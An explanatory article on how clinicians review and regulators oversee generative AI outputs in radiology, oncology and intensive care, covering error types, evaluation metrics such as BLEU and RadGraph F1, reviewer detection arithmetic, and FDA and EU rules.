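# Human oversight of generative AI in radiology, oncology and intensive care: how validation and clinician review differ

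## What does a clinician check when AI writes a report, a treatment recommendation or an intensive care summary?

Generative AI is software that produces new content. In medicine, it mostly produces text from images, records or questions. Hospitals are testing it in three specialties where that text directly informs decisions about patients. It drafts reports on scans in radiology, recommends treatment in oncology, and summarises or interprets the condition of intensive care patients, whose records grow by the hour. Most of these uses rely on two kinds of model. A large language model (LLM) learns from text and then answers questions and writes documents. A vision-language model also takes images, so it can write a report from an X-ray.

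In principle, all three specialties have the same safeguard, a qualified clinician who checks the text before it affects care or soon after. Whatever the law requires, the value of this review depends on what the clinician can compare the text with and how long the comparison takes. Researchers have paid little attention to how these two factors vary between specialties. Peng, Tuo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the generative era*, analysed 2,226 papers on LLMs in health care and noted that comparisons between specialties remain limited.

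### Three cases

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model that drafts X-ray reports in everyday use at Northwestern Medicine, a twelve-hospital academic health system based in Chicago. The model receives the new image, one earlier image for comparison, the type of examination, the reason for ordering it and the name of the radiologist who will read it. About three seconds later, a complete draft appears in the radiologist's usual dictation software. The radiologist looks at the image, edits the draft and signs the report, which other doctors then act on. For the median chest X-ray, radiologists substituted, added or deleted about 31 words for every 100 words of draft, compared with about 63 for other body parts.

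The oncology case comes from a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment recommendation for each cancer patient. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two small LLMs on an ordinary laptop for 17 patients of the board in Mainz, Germany. Each model received the information the board gets at registration and returned a treatment recommendation. This information covered diagnosis, tumour stage, imaging and pathology reports, earlier treatment, other illnesses and the question for the meeting. The board discussed each patient as usual and agreed on its own recommendation before reading the two from the models. The ethics committee let members change their decision only where an LLM had raised something they had overlooked or misjudged. That happened once, when an output mentioned an incidental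 finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. Other outputs contained mistakes that take a specialist to spot. One described a tissue sample from a diagnostic endoscopy as an operation that left tumour at the margin.

The intensive care case is invented, but *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) lists the task among the plausible uses. A patient with pneumonia has been on a ventilator for three days. Before the morning round, an LLM receives the last twelve hours of the record, including ventilator settings, vital signs, blood results, drug charts, nursing notes and the text of an overnight X-ray report. It returns a one-paragraph summary: oxygen needs falling, blood pressure support down, kidney function slightly worse, antibiotics unchanged. The intensive care doctor should check the summary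 against the record before taking it to the bedside, where the team decides whether to start weaning the patient off the ventilator. If the summary omits that a nurse had to raise the sedation twice at four in the morning because the patient was fighting the ventilator, the team's plan may be wrong even though every sentence in the summary is true.

### What counts as an error in a paragraph

The missing sedation is an omission error, a clinically relevant fact or finding that the output leaves out. A commission error is a statement that the patient's data do not support, including invented findings, usually called hallucinations. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, counted both kinds in progress notes that LLMs wrote from transcripts of simulated rounds. They broke each case into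 separate clinical facts and classified each one. Across two models and five cases, 15.5% of the facts were omissions, 2.6% were commissions, and another 7.2% were partly wrong or incomplete.

Five simulated cases are a small sample, but the imbalance between omissions and commission errors matters because omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. A reader who suspects a commission error can check the statement against the record. To notice an omission, the reader must already know the missing fact or go back through the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

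Validation means testing whether a tool performs well enough for a stated use, in the patients and setting where staff will use it. The test needs a reference standard, the answer against which testers score the output, such as an expert panel's reading of a scan. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* used the tumour board's decision for each of 300 patients.

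Software that answers yes or no is easy to score, because anyone who repeats the count with the same criteria should get the same number. Besides offering the model's draft reports to radiologists, Huang and colleagues used them to flag one urgent condition, an unexpected pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). Among 97,651 X-rays, 33 met their criteria and the system had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%.

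There is no such count for a full report. It may contain a dozen claims of very different importance, and a claim can be right but vague, or name the right finding on the wrong side. Two good radiologists will also describe the same normal chest in different words. Graders therefore have to use judgement. Huang and colleagues gave theirs a four-point scale built around "critical" findings, those that would change the patient's immediate management if reported wrongly, and let each grader decide which findings were critical. The graders agreed unanimously on 61.4% of the reports. The three doctors who sorted facts for Verma and colleagues began with a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and had to discuss their disagreements.

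Automatic scoring avoids the disagreement, usually by comparing the wording of the output with that of a reference text. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) points out that these common metrics miss clinical accuracy and the quality of the reasoning. For example, removing "no" from "no pneumothorax" reverses the finding, but a long report keeps nearly all its overlap with the reference.

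Statements labelled "hallucinations" can differ in how much risk they pose to patients. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, raters checked summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients. When an LLM inferred from the vital signs that a patient was stable, they marked this as a hallucination because nobody on the call had said so, although no rater called the inference inaccurate. Other summaries said a drug had already been given when the referring doctor had only considered it. A simple count of unsupported statements would treat the two the same, but only the second could lead the next doctor to withhold a drug in the mistaken belief that the patient had already received it.

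In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded the models' outputs, generally in panels of five or fewer. They doubt that one universal standard for this evaluation can suffice. They contrast clinical and public health uses rather than specialties, but the case for separate standards looks at least as strong when radiology, oncology and intensive care are compared.

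### Four ways the specialties differ

| | Radiology report | Cancer treatment advice | Intensive care summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer can check it against | The image itself, earlier images, sometimes a later CT | Guidelines and the board's own judgement | The record for facts; no settled answer for interpretation |
| Time for the check | Minutes | Often days | Minutes, between other tasks |
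| Undoing the action | Easy to amend the text, harder to undo what followed | Impossible for surgery and radiation | Ranges from trivial to impossible |
| When an error shows | Hours to years | Months to years | Minutes to days |

A radiologist is best placed to make the check in the first row, because the draft and the image it describes are on screen together. Most claims in the text can be checked against a specific place on the image, though the radiologist can still misread it.

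A tumour board has nothing comparable. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports that LLM recommendations for liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers matched the board's in roughly 60 to 70% of cases, and argues that a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, since boards also weigh local practice and the patient's circumstances. That is fair, but if the board's decision is not the one correct answer, matching it does not prove an LLM right either.

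In intensive care, a clinician can check a statement such as "Potassium 5.9" directly against the record, but "Improving, ready to wean" is an interpretation. What the treating doctors did next is a poor reference for checking it, although it is the obvious one. In *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), senior intensive care physicians reviewed 2,196 recorded actions with knowledge of the whole course of each stay. They rated 72% as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5% as potentially harmful. An LLM that imitated the original doctors perfectly would repeat the potentially harmful actions and still get full marks when scored against the record.

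The time available for checking varies just as much. The radiologists at Northwestern spent an average of 160 seconds documenting each X-ray with an AI draft, including any checking, and 189 seconds without one. A cancer treatment decision can usually wait until somebody has looked up the guideline or found the missing scan. In the intensive care records that Shen and colleagues studied, clinical actions were an average of 22 minutes apart. At that rate, there would be about 32 actions in the twelve hours of the invented case, and a summary that takes half an hour to verify is somewhat out of date by the time the check is finished.

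A radiologist can correct a signed report with an addendum, but by then the emergency department may already have sent the patient home. Radiologists seldom add one. Huang and colleagues found 17 addenda among 11,980 reports written with the model and 16 among the same number written without it. In oncology, the errors that Buhr and colleagues recorded included recommending further treatment after surgery for patients without the risk factors that call for it, and failing to recommend it for patients with those risk factors. Clinicians cannot reverse a course of radiation, and starting one months late may make it less effective.

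Devanand and colleagues sort intensive care uses of AI into three tiers by reversibility, potential for harm and the amount of human judgement needed. Drafting a discharge summary is in the lowest tier. The ward-round summary is in the middle tier, provided a clinician checks it against the record. Drug doses, ventilator settings and end-of-life decisions are in the top tier, which they consider unsuitable for routine use. The upper two tiers are less separate than they look, because a summary that describes a patient as "improving" can easily lead to a change in ventilator settings.

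How soon an error comes to light varies. A missed pneumothorax may become obvious the same afternoon, while a small tumour left out of the report can go unnoticed until the next scan or the first symptoms. Breast screening programmes deal with this by counting interval cancers, those that surface between screening rounds, but the count takes years. The delay is as long in oncology, and the feedback is less reliable because cancers also return after correct treatment, so one relapse is weak evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Intensive care gives the fastest feedback, but it can be hard to interpret because very sick patients also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the summary.

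### What review does to the error rate

A little arithmetic shows why all this matters for testing. Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let d be the reviewer detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the clinician notices and corrects. And let w be the share of correct outputs that the clinician spoils, for instance by deleting a true finding. The wrong outputs that slip through and the right ones that the reviewer damages add up to

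error after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)w

If p = 4%, d = 80% and w = 1% (illustrative figures, not measurements), the first term is 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.80%, the second is 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.96%, and the total is 1.76%. Review cuts the error rate by more than half, but the reviewer introduced most of the remaining errors. Review lowers the error rate only if pd is larger than (1 − p)w, which here requires a detection rate above 24%. If the same reviewer checks a better model, with p = 1%, the total is 1.19%, slightly worse than the 1% error rate without review.

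In practice, d will not stay constant as p improves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, and people have good reason to check less carefully when a model is nearly always right. If p falls from 4% to 2% while d falls from 80% to 50%, the error after review rises from 1.76% to 1.98%. The formula is crude because it treats each output as either right or wrong and counts a wrong date the same as a missed pneumothorax. But it shows that testing the model alone measures only p.

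The same limit applies to shadow deployment, in which a hospital runs the tool on live patients but hides its output from the clinicians treating them. Huang and colleagues tested their pneumothorax alarm this way for eleven weeks. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* evaluated a chest X-ray tool the same way in the British National Health Service, partly because hidden output cannot cause automation bias. For the same reason, shadow deployment cannot show how much automation bias the tool would cause if clinicians saw its output.

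The gap between p and the final result can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without the LLM GPT-4. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, and neither result could have been predicted from the model's score.

A hospital also cannot measure d from its editing logs. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, observe that a draft may have few edits because it was accurate or because its reader was careless. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. They cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital charts, where human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and human abstractors. To measure d, someone has to establish independently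 which outputs were wrong, then check what the reviewer did with them.

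## What do regulators require in each specialty?

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, based partly on whether a clinician can check its output. If software is a device, its maker may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence before selling it. The European Union has no matching exemption and treats much of the same software as a device. Its AI Act adds a separate duty to make human oversight workable.

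### The American exemption

The exemption has four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with dozens of examples. This guidance, reissued on 29 January, is not binding, but it shows where the agency intends to enforce the law. To stay outside device law, software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns and signals from systems that measure the body.
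2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that drafts reports from X-rays fails the first condition, which is enough to make it a device. Under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that only turns a radiologist's existing findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation. Software that also analyses the image to produce the findings is a device, and this includes the drafting model at Northwestern.

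Software that analyzes images can never qualify for an exemption built around independent review, even though radiologists have the best material to check a draft against. The exemption's first condition depends only on what goes into the software, and the FDA has regulated image analysis as a device function for many years.

Software that gives cancer treatment advice has a better chance of being exempt from device regulation. A radiology report counts as medical information even though the scan behind it is an image, so the text that the Mainz tumour board gave its two models would probably meet the first two conditions for exemption if American law applied. Software that recommends drugs from a gene sequencer's variant file is a device, because the FDA treats the sequence as a pattern, but software that works from a mutation result can remain exempt if the clinician types in the result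 from an FDA-authorised test.

The third condition is harder for the Mainz models to meet because each returned a treatment recommendation. The FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, but regards a specific treatment output as a directive. Under its January revision, the agency will not enforce device requirements for software that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is weaker protection than the exemption, since the FDA can withdraw it for a product or a whole category, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. It also fits tumour boards poorly, because the same software will be used for patients who have one accepted treatment and for those who come to the board because specialists could reasonably disagree.

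Whether software meets the fourth condition depends largely on what it shows the clinician. In one FDA example, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It can be exempt because it shows which patient details it used, how the studies were selected, how strong each one is and which ones best match the patient, and it provides the full study reports. Similar software for depression treatments fails the condition because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

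In a March 2026 town hall, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official said that an LLM function may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. But a persuasive paragraph of reasons from an LLM would fall well short of the chemotherapy example. The FDA also recommends a plain description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and what data they used. A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not have that information.

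The intensive care summary is the hardest to classify, because some of its sentences fall under device regulation and others can be exempt. The FDA lists patient data summaries among the functions that meet the third condition, and a single blood result is medical information. Repeated measurements, however, can count as a pattern, even when the software takes them from the patient's record instead of the monitor. The agency's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate to detect deterioration. In another example, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt.

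In the invented case, "kidney function slightly worse" might pass as a comparison of daily blood results. "Oxygen needs falling" probably would not, because it interprets twelve hours of ventilator and monitor readings. The FDA acknowledges that there is a continuum between single and continuous samples, and its examples show no obvious cut-off. It counts a series of troponin tests (a blood marker of heart damage) over 24 hours as a pattern.

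### Enough time to review

Software can also count as a device because it supports time-critical decisions. In January 2026 the FDA moved its consideration of such decisions from the third condition to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device, even if it uses only text and laboratory results.

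Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's account, concludes that the move left the overall approach unchanged and that the FDA still has not explained when a decision is time-critical. An official partly clarified this at the town hall, saying that software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the fourth condition, but other warnings about the next 24 hours might not. Use in an intensive care unit does not by itself make software a device.

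Whether the software meets the time criterion depends on the decision it is intended to support. A summary for the morning round might meet it if the team can open the chart before starting to wean the patient off the ventilator, but a summary intended for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing would not.

None of this measures whether clinicians carry out the review, because the fourth condition concerns what the software enables them to do. At the town hall, the FDA had no specific recommendation on what usability evidence would show adequate independent review, although it can request such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies. A tool can therefore stay outside device law because a clinician could catch its errors, even if no one has measured the reviewer detection rate.

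### The FDA's ideas for generative devices

The exemption settles only whether software is a device. How makers should test a generative device is still undecided, and the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject on 18 August 2026. On the page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change of policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for these ideas. Comments closed on 19 October. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years; the FDA issued key guidance only years after a 2019 paper on AI devices.

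The paper sorts functions along two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions:

- **Informational, non-directive:** a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- **Informational, action-directing:** a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised by a professional:** the software acts, for example by starting a set of clinical orders, under a professional's supervision.
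- **Action-taking, fully autonomous:** the software acts without that supervision.

The other axis is how severe the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

The FDA has not placed the three example cases on these axes. The placements below are the writer's own.

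| Case | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft X-ray report | Informational, mostly non-directive | Limited to severe, depending on the finding | Advice to order an urgent scan makes it action-directing |
| Cancer treatment recommendation | Informational, action-directing | Severe, often irreversible | A list of options with evidence is less directive |
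| Intensive care summary | Informational, non-directive while it restates the record | Limited to severe | "Ready to wean" makes it action-directing |

Radiology's placement is the most debatable. Crowell & Moring count assigning a diagnosis as taking action, and a draft report often contains a diagnosis. The draft counts as information, rather than action, only if the radiologist makes a real decision when signing it.

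According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA suggests that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". A disclaimer telling patients to talk to their doctor may not make an output less directive, and labeling it "draft for physician review" probably wouldn't work any better.

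Two of the paper's refinements matter most for intensive care. The FDA is considering a higher risk position for signal-processing functions, because users often cannot tell whether the output is correct. For tools that determine when to escalate care, it is weighing both missed deteriorations, which delay treatment, and needless alarms, which take up staff time and gradually erode trust.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with ISO 14971, a risk management standard for devices that combines the probability of harm with its severity. More autonomy means less oversight, which makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm. This is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes in advance that supervision is effective. If radiologists miss half of a model's errors, supervision reduces risk much less than a label such as "supervised by a professional" suggests.

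### From benchmarks to patients

The FDA models its testing before sale on how doctors qualify, with examinations first and then supervised practice. The first part is benchmarking, which uses reusable tests with fixed datasets. The law firm Wilson Sonsini identifies three basic areas: safety (whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour), clinical proficiency (whether it can do its task) and generalisability (whether it can still do its task under the range of conditions it will meet in practice). Agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps, would face additional tests. Hall Render's account also includes communication quality.

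Makers would test the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and user interface, because a general model's score is weak evidence of how well a device built on it performs. They would also fix the scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance. Lenz objects that pass marks should follow from a product's design requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Lenz argues that this question should be addressed before discussing test methods.

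The second part is clinical confirmation under real or realistic conditions. The paper names five forms:

- **Retrospective evaluation** uses inputs from real patients, such as last year's chest X-rays.
- **Shadow deployment** is the method Huang and colleagues used to test their pneumothorax alarm.
- **Standardised patient interactions** suit a conversational tool better than any of the three example cases.
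- **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases.
- **A prospective study** follows use as it happens and can be a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device, which is understandable because trials are slow and models change quickly. But a maker could complete any of the first four without a clinician ever using the output to treat a patient, so it would not learn how often clinicians correct that output. The agency seems aware of this problem. Wilson Sonsini reports that, for some uses, the FDA would consider evaluating the clinician and the AI together.

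The FDA also asks whether the device should be compared with a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, ordinary clinicians, or the care a patient would receive without it, including delayed specialist review or no intervention. This last comparison could make a large difference. A draft X-ray report that looks mediocre beside an expert panel's work might still help at night if no radiologist would otherwise see the image until morning.

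This does not establish how much evidence a maker needs. Covington notes that the paper does not assign levels of testing to regions of the grid, or connect the grid with the FDA's three existing device classes. The paper also leaves open which generative functions are devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the decision-support exemption is unchanged and that the two frameworks do not match exactly. The FDA also asks whether stronger monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand.

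### What the FDA has authorised

MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Several companies have instead obtained the FDA's breakthrough device designation for software that drafts radiology reports. In March the FDA gave it to Cognita's chest X-ray model, reportedly the first generative AI in radiology to receive it (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc (2026) announced a designation for First Read, its chest X-ray drafting tool, on 25 June. Harrison.ai announced its own in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

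Breakthrough designation speeds up a device's development and review, but it is not approval, though the two are easily confused. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* makes clear that a designated device must still meet the agency's standards for safety and effectiveness before the FDA authorises its sale. A hospital that reads "FDA breakthrough" in a brochure learns that the agency will give the product priority, but not how often the product's drafts are wrong.

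The FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software in September 2026. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, says the software detects and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules and pneumothorax. It could be mistaken for a drafting tool because it comes from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Evidence that it detects abnormalities well would not show whether a model can write a sound report.

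In oncology and intensive care, a lack of FDA authorisations is a less reliable guide to what hospitals are using, because a text tool that meets all four conditions needs no authorisation. A hospital can start using such a tool without an FDA reviewer seeing its results.

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. This applies even if a clinician can review the software's reasoning. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa by default, in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

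On a plain reading, software that drafts X-ray reports is at least class IIa and probably higher, since a missed pneumothorax can kill. Software that recommends cancer treatment appears to be class IIb or III. The classification of the intensive care summary tool depends on the summary's content. A tool that only stores or passes on the record may not be a device, while one that monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger is class IIb. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

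The AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that must undergo that assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

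These duties go further than the fourth American condition because they cover the reviewer as well as the software. A hospital that gave an intensive care doctor thirty seconds to approve each summary would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the date at 2 August 2027, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones it to as late as 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the duties apply directly. Until the duties apply, the Medical Device Regulation is the main safeguard.

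### Who answers for an error

In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies should share the work of monitoring a device after sale. This question reflects an older dispute about who is responsible when a wrong output harms a patient.

Physician and hospital groups had taken positions before the paper appeared. The American Medical Association's 2019 policy holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. The policy assigns liability to an organisation if it requires doctors to use a tool and thereby prevents them from reducing the risk. In late 2025, the American Hospital Association told federal officials that hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in opaque models, and asked for standards that vendors would have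 to meet after deployment.

The physicians' position is clearest for autonomous systems, but none of the three examples involves one. In each, a clinician signs the report, agrees the treatment or leads the round, so the manufacturer can argue that the clinician made the decision. The American exemption strengthens this argument, because a manufacturer can stay outside device law by designing software that clinicians are not supposed to rely on primarily.

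Manufacturers that build on another company's model have limited information about it. The FDA's paper suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer could give the agency confidential details of training data, known failures and planned updates. The device maker could refer to the file without seeing everything in it. Hall Render stresses that the maker would still have to show its own product is safe and effective. The firm advises companies to seek audit rights and notice of updates in their contracts, and hospitals to plan for local validation, training and incident reporting.

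European law is shifting some liability towards manufacturers. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective software can therefore claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The patient must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, which may be difficult when a clinician edited its output.

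The case for holding the clinician responsible is strongest in radiology, where the clinician who signs the report can see the image. It is weaker for a tumour board that receives a recommendation without the supporting evidence, and weakest for urgent decisions in intensive care. The FDA regulates time-critical software because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its output, so the maker of such a tool can hardly rely on that review as its main defence.

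## How is an AI-drafted radiology report tested?

The FDA's discussion paper does not specify which tests a generative device should pass. For draft radiology reports, researchers mostly use four tests. Software can compare the draft's wording with a radiologist's report on the same image, or compare the findings in the two reports. Radiologists can grade the draft for omissions and incorrect statements. They can also grade AI and human reports together without knowing the source of each. Software scoring takes very little effort to repeat, and most published results come from it.

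### Shared words

The oldest scores count the words that the draft shares with a reference report. BLEU, which was developed for machine translation, measures how many of the draft's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in the reference, and penalizes drafts that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE, designed for summaries, puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the draft. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps.

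BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely a draft's wording matches a reference report, can be high even when the draft reverses a finding. Suppose a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray reads: "The heart size is normal and the lungs are clear. No pneumothorax is seen at the time of this examination." A model's draft omits only the word "No", and so reports air around the lung. The radiologist's report contains all 19 of the draft's words, 17 of its 18 two-word sequences, 15 of its 17 three-word sequences and 13 of its 16 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of those four shares (0.907) by a length penalty (0.949), which gives 0.86 out of 1. ROUGE-L is 0.97. In a 100-word report, the same deletion would leave ROUGE-L above 0.99.

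Another model writes, "Normal heart size and clear lungs. No pneumothorax." Any doctor would read this as the same report, but its BLEU score is zero because no three-word sequence matches.

| Draft | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Matching terms (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original without "No" (dangerous) | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Short version (correct) | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

### Shared findings

The last column is a simplified, hand-counted version of RadGraph F1, which ignores most of the wording. RadGraph picks out the anatomical terms and observations in each report, labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and links related terms, such as a nodule and the part of the lung it lies in. F1 combines precision (the share of the draft's items that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's items that the draft includes). The invented report has six terms: heart, size,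 normal, lungs, clear and pneumothorax, the last marked absent. If the draft omits the "No", pneumothorax no longer matches, but the other five terms do.

RadGraph F1 ranks the two drafts correctly, but 0.83 is a high score for a report with a false pneumothorax, because the metric gives that error no more weight than a mistake about heart size.

Real drafts score far lower. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, ran the vision-language model RadVLM on 3,000 public chest X-ray studies and found a mean RadGraph F1 of 0.251 for the findings section. The impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report, averaged 0.498 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context. The two scores can't be compared directly because they use different scales and describe different sections. Part of the shortfall in the findings score may come from harmless details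 that one writer mentions and another leaves out, so 0.251 does not mean that three quarters of the findings were false.

Some researchers reduce each report to a checklist of diagnoses and compare the checklists. This catches the missing "No", but as *CXR-LLaVA* (2025) acknowledges of its own evaluation, this method ignores the location and number of lesions. A draft that puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side would still get a perfect score.

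Newer metrics use an LLM to compare the findings. The metric in *RadMatch* (2026) turns each report into a list of findings sorted by clinical significance. It pairs the two lists, then applies fixed rules followed by an LLM judge to mark each finding as correct, partly correct, incorrect, missing (an omission error) or spurious (a commission error). It also calculates precision and recall for the significant findings alone, so that a correct heart size cannot offset a false pneumothorax.

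Developers check such a metric by comparing its scores with radiologists' error counts. *CRIMSON* (2026) did this on 50 cases in which six radiologists had counted the clinically significant errors. Its error count followed theirs closely, and more closely still when each error was weighted by severity. Fifty cases is a small sample for a metric that developers may run on thousands of reports.

LLM judges tend to mark down differences of style, as *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) notes. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) sets out a good way to measure this problem in any metric. The researchers rewrote human reports in the various ways a practising radiologist might have phrased them, and asked radiologists to confirm that the rewrites were realistic and clinically equivalent. A metric is measuring style if a draft's score changes when only the style of the reference report has changed.

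### Grading by radiologists

A radiologist can grade a draft by checking it against the image, so its wording doesn't have to match another report. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes such a test of the model MAIRA-X. Radiologists scored each report as having a critical error, having a minor error or being acceptable. They also marked sentences that needed correcting and listed omissions. They graded the original human reports in the same way. MAIRA-X averaged 0.06 critical errors per report (roughly one in 17 reports), and the originals averaged 0.03 (roughly one in 33). For errors of any kind, the averages were 0.29 for MAIRA-X and 0.22 for the originals.

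The 0.06 can't be judged good or bad without the human reports for comparison. The doubling of critical errors is more informative than that figure alone, because graders who are strict with the model are presumably just as strict with their colleagues.

Studies also define errors differently. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted as hallucinations only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a reference to a phone call with another doctor. They counted a pneumothorax that was not there as a false positive. Both are commission errors as defined earlier, and the false pneumothorax is usually the more dangerous. A hospital that takes a reported hallucination rate of 0.3% for the rate of all invented findings will badly underestimate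 the risk.

### Which answer counts as right

Software scores normally use signed reports as the reference standard because hospitals already have millions of them. But signed reports contain mistakes. If the radiologist missed a nodule and the model found it, the score counts the nodule as a commission error. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists instead graded both the AI's findings and the original findings against the images for 97 X-ray studies, using the same rules for both.

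An imperfect reference can greatly distort a model's score. Suppose signed reports are the reference and are right about some finding in 90% of cases. A perfect model would then score 90%. A model that is also right in 90% of cases, but makes its mistakes independently of the radiologist, would score 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, because on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers agree). A model that had learned to repeat the radiologist's mistakes could score higher than the perfect model.

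A panel of radiologists can correct one person's mistake, but they all look at the same X-ray and may all miss a tumour hidden behind the heart. A CT scan would probably show it. Lim and colleagues included only patients who had a CT on the same day as their X-ray. CT showed a nodule or mass in 112 patients, which the radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned in 23 cases and the best model's reports mentioned in 41.

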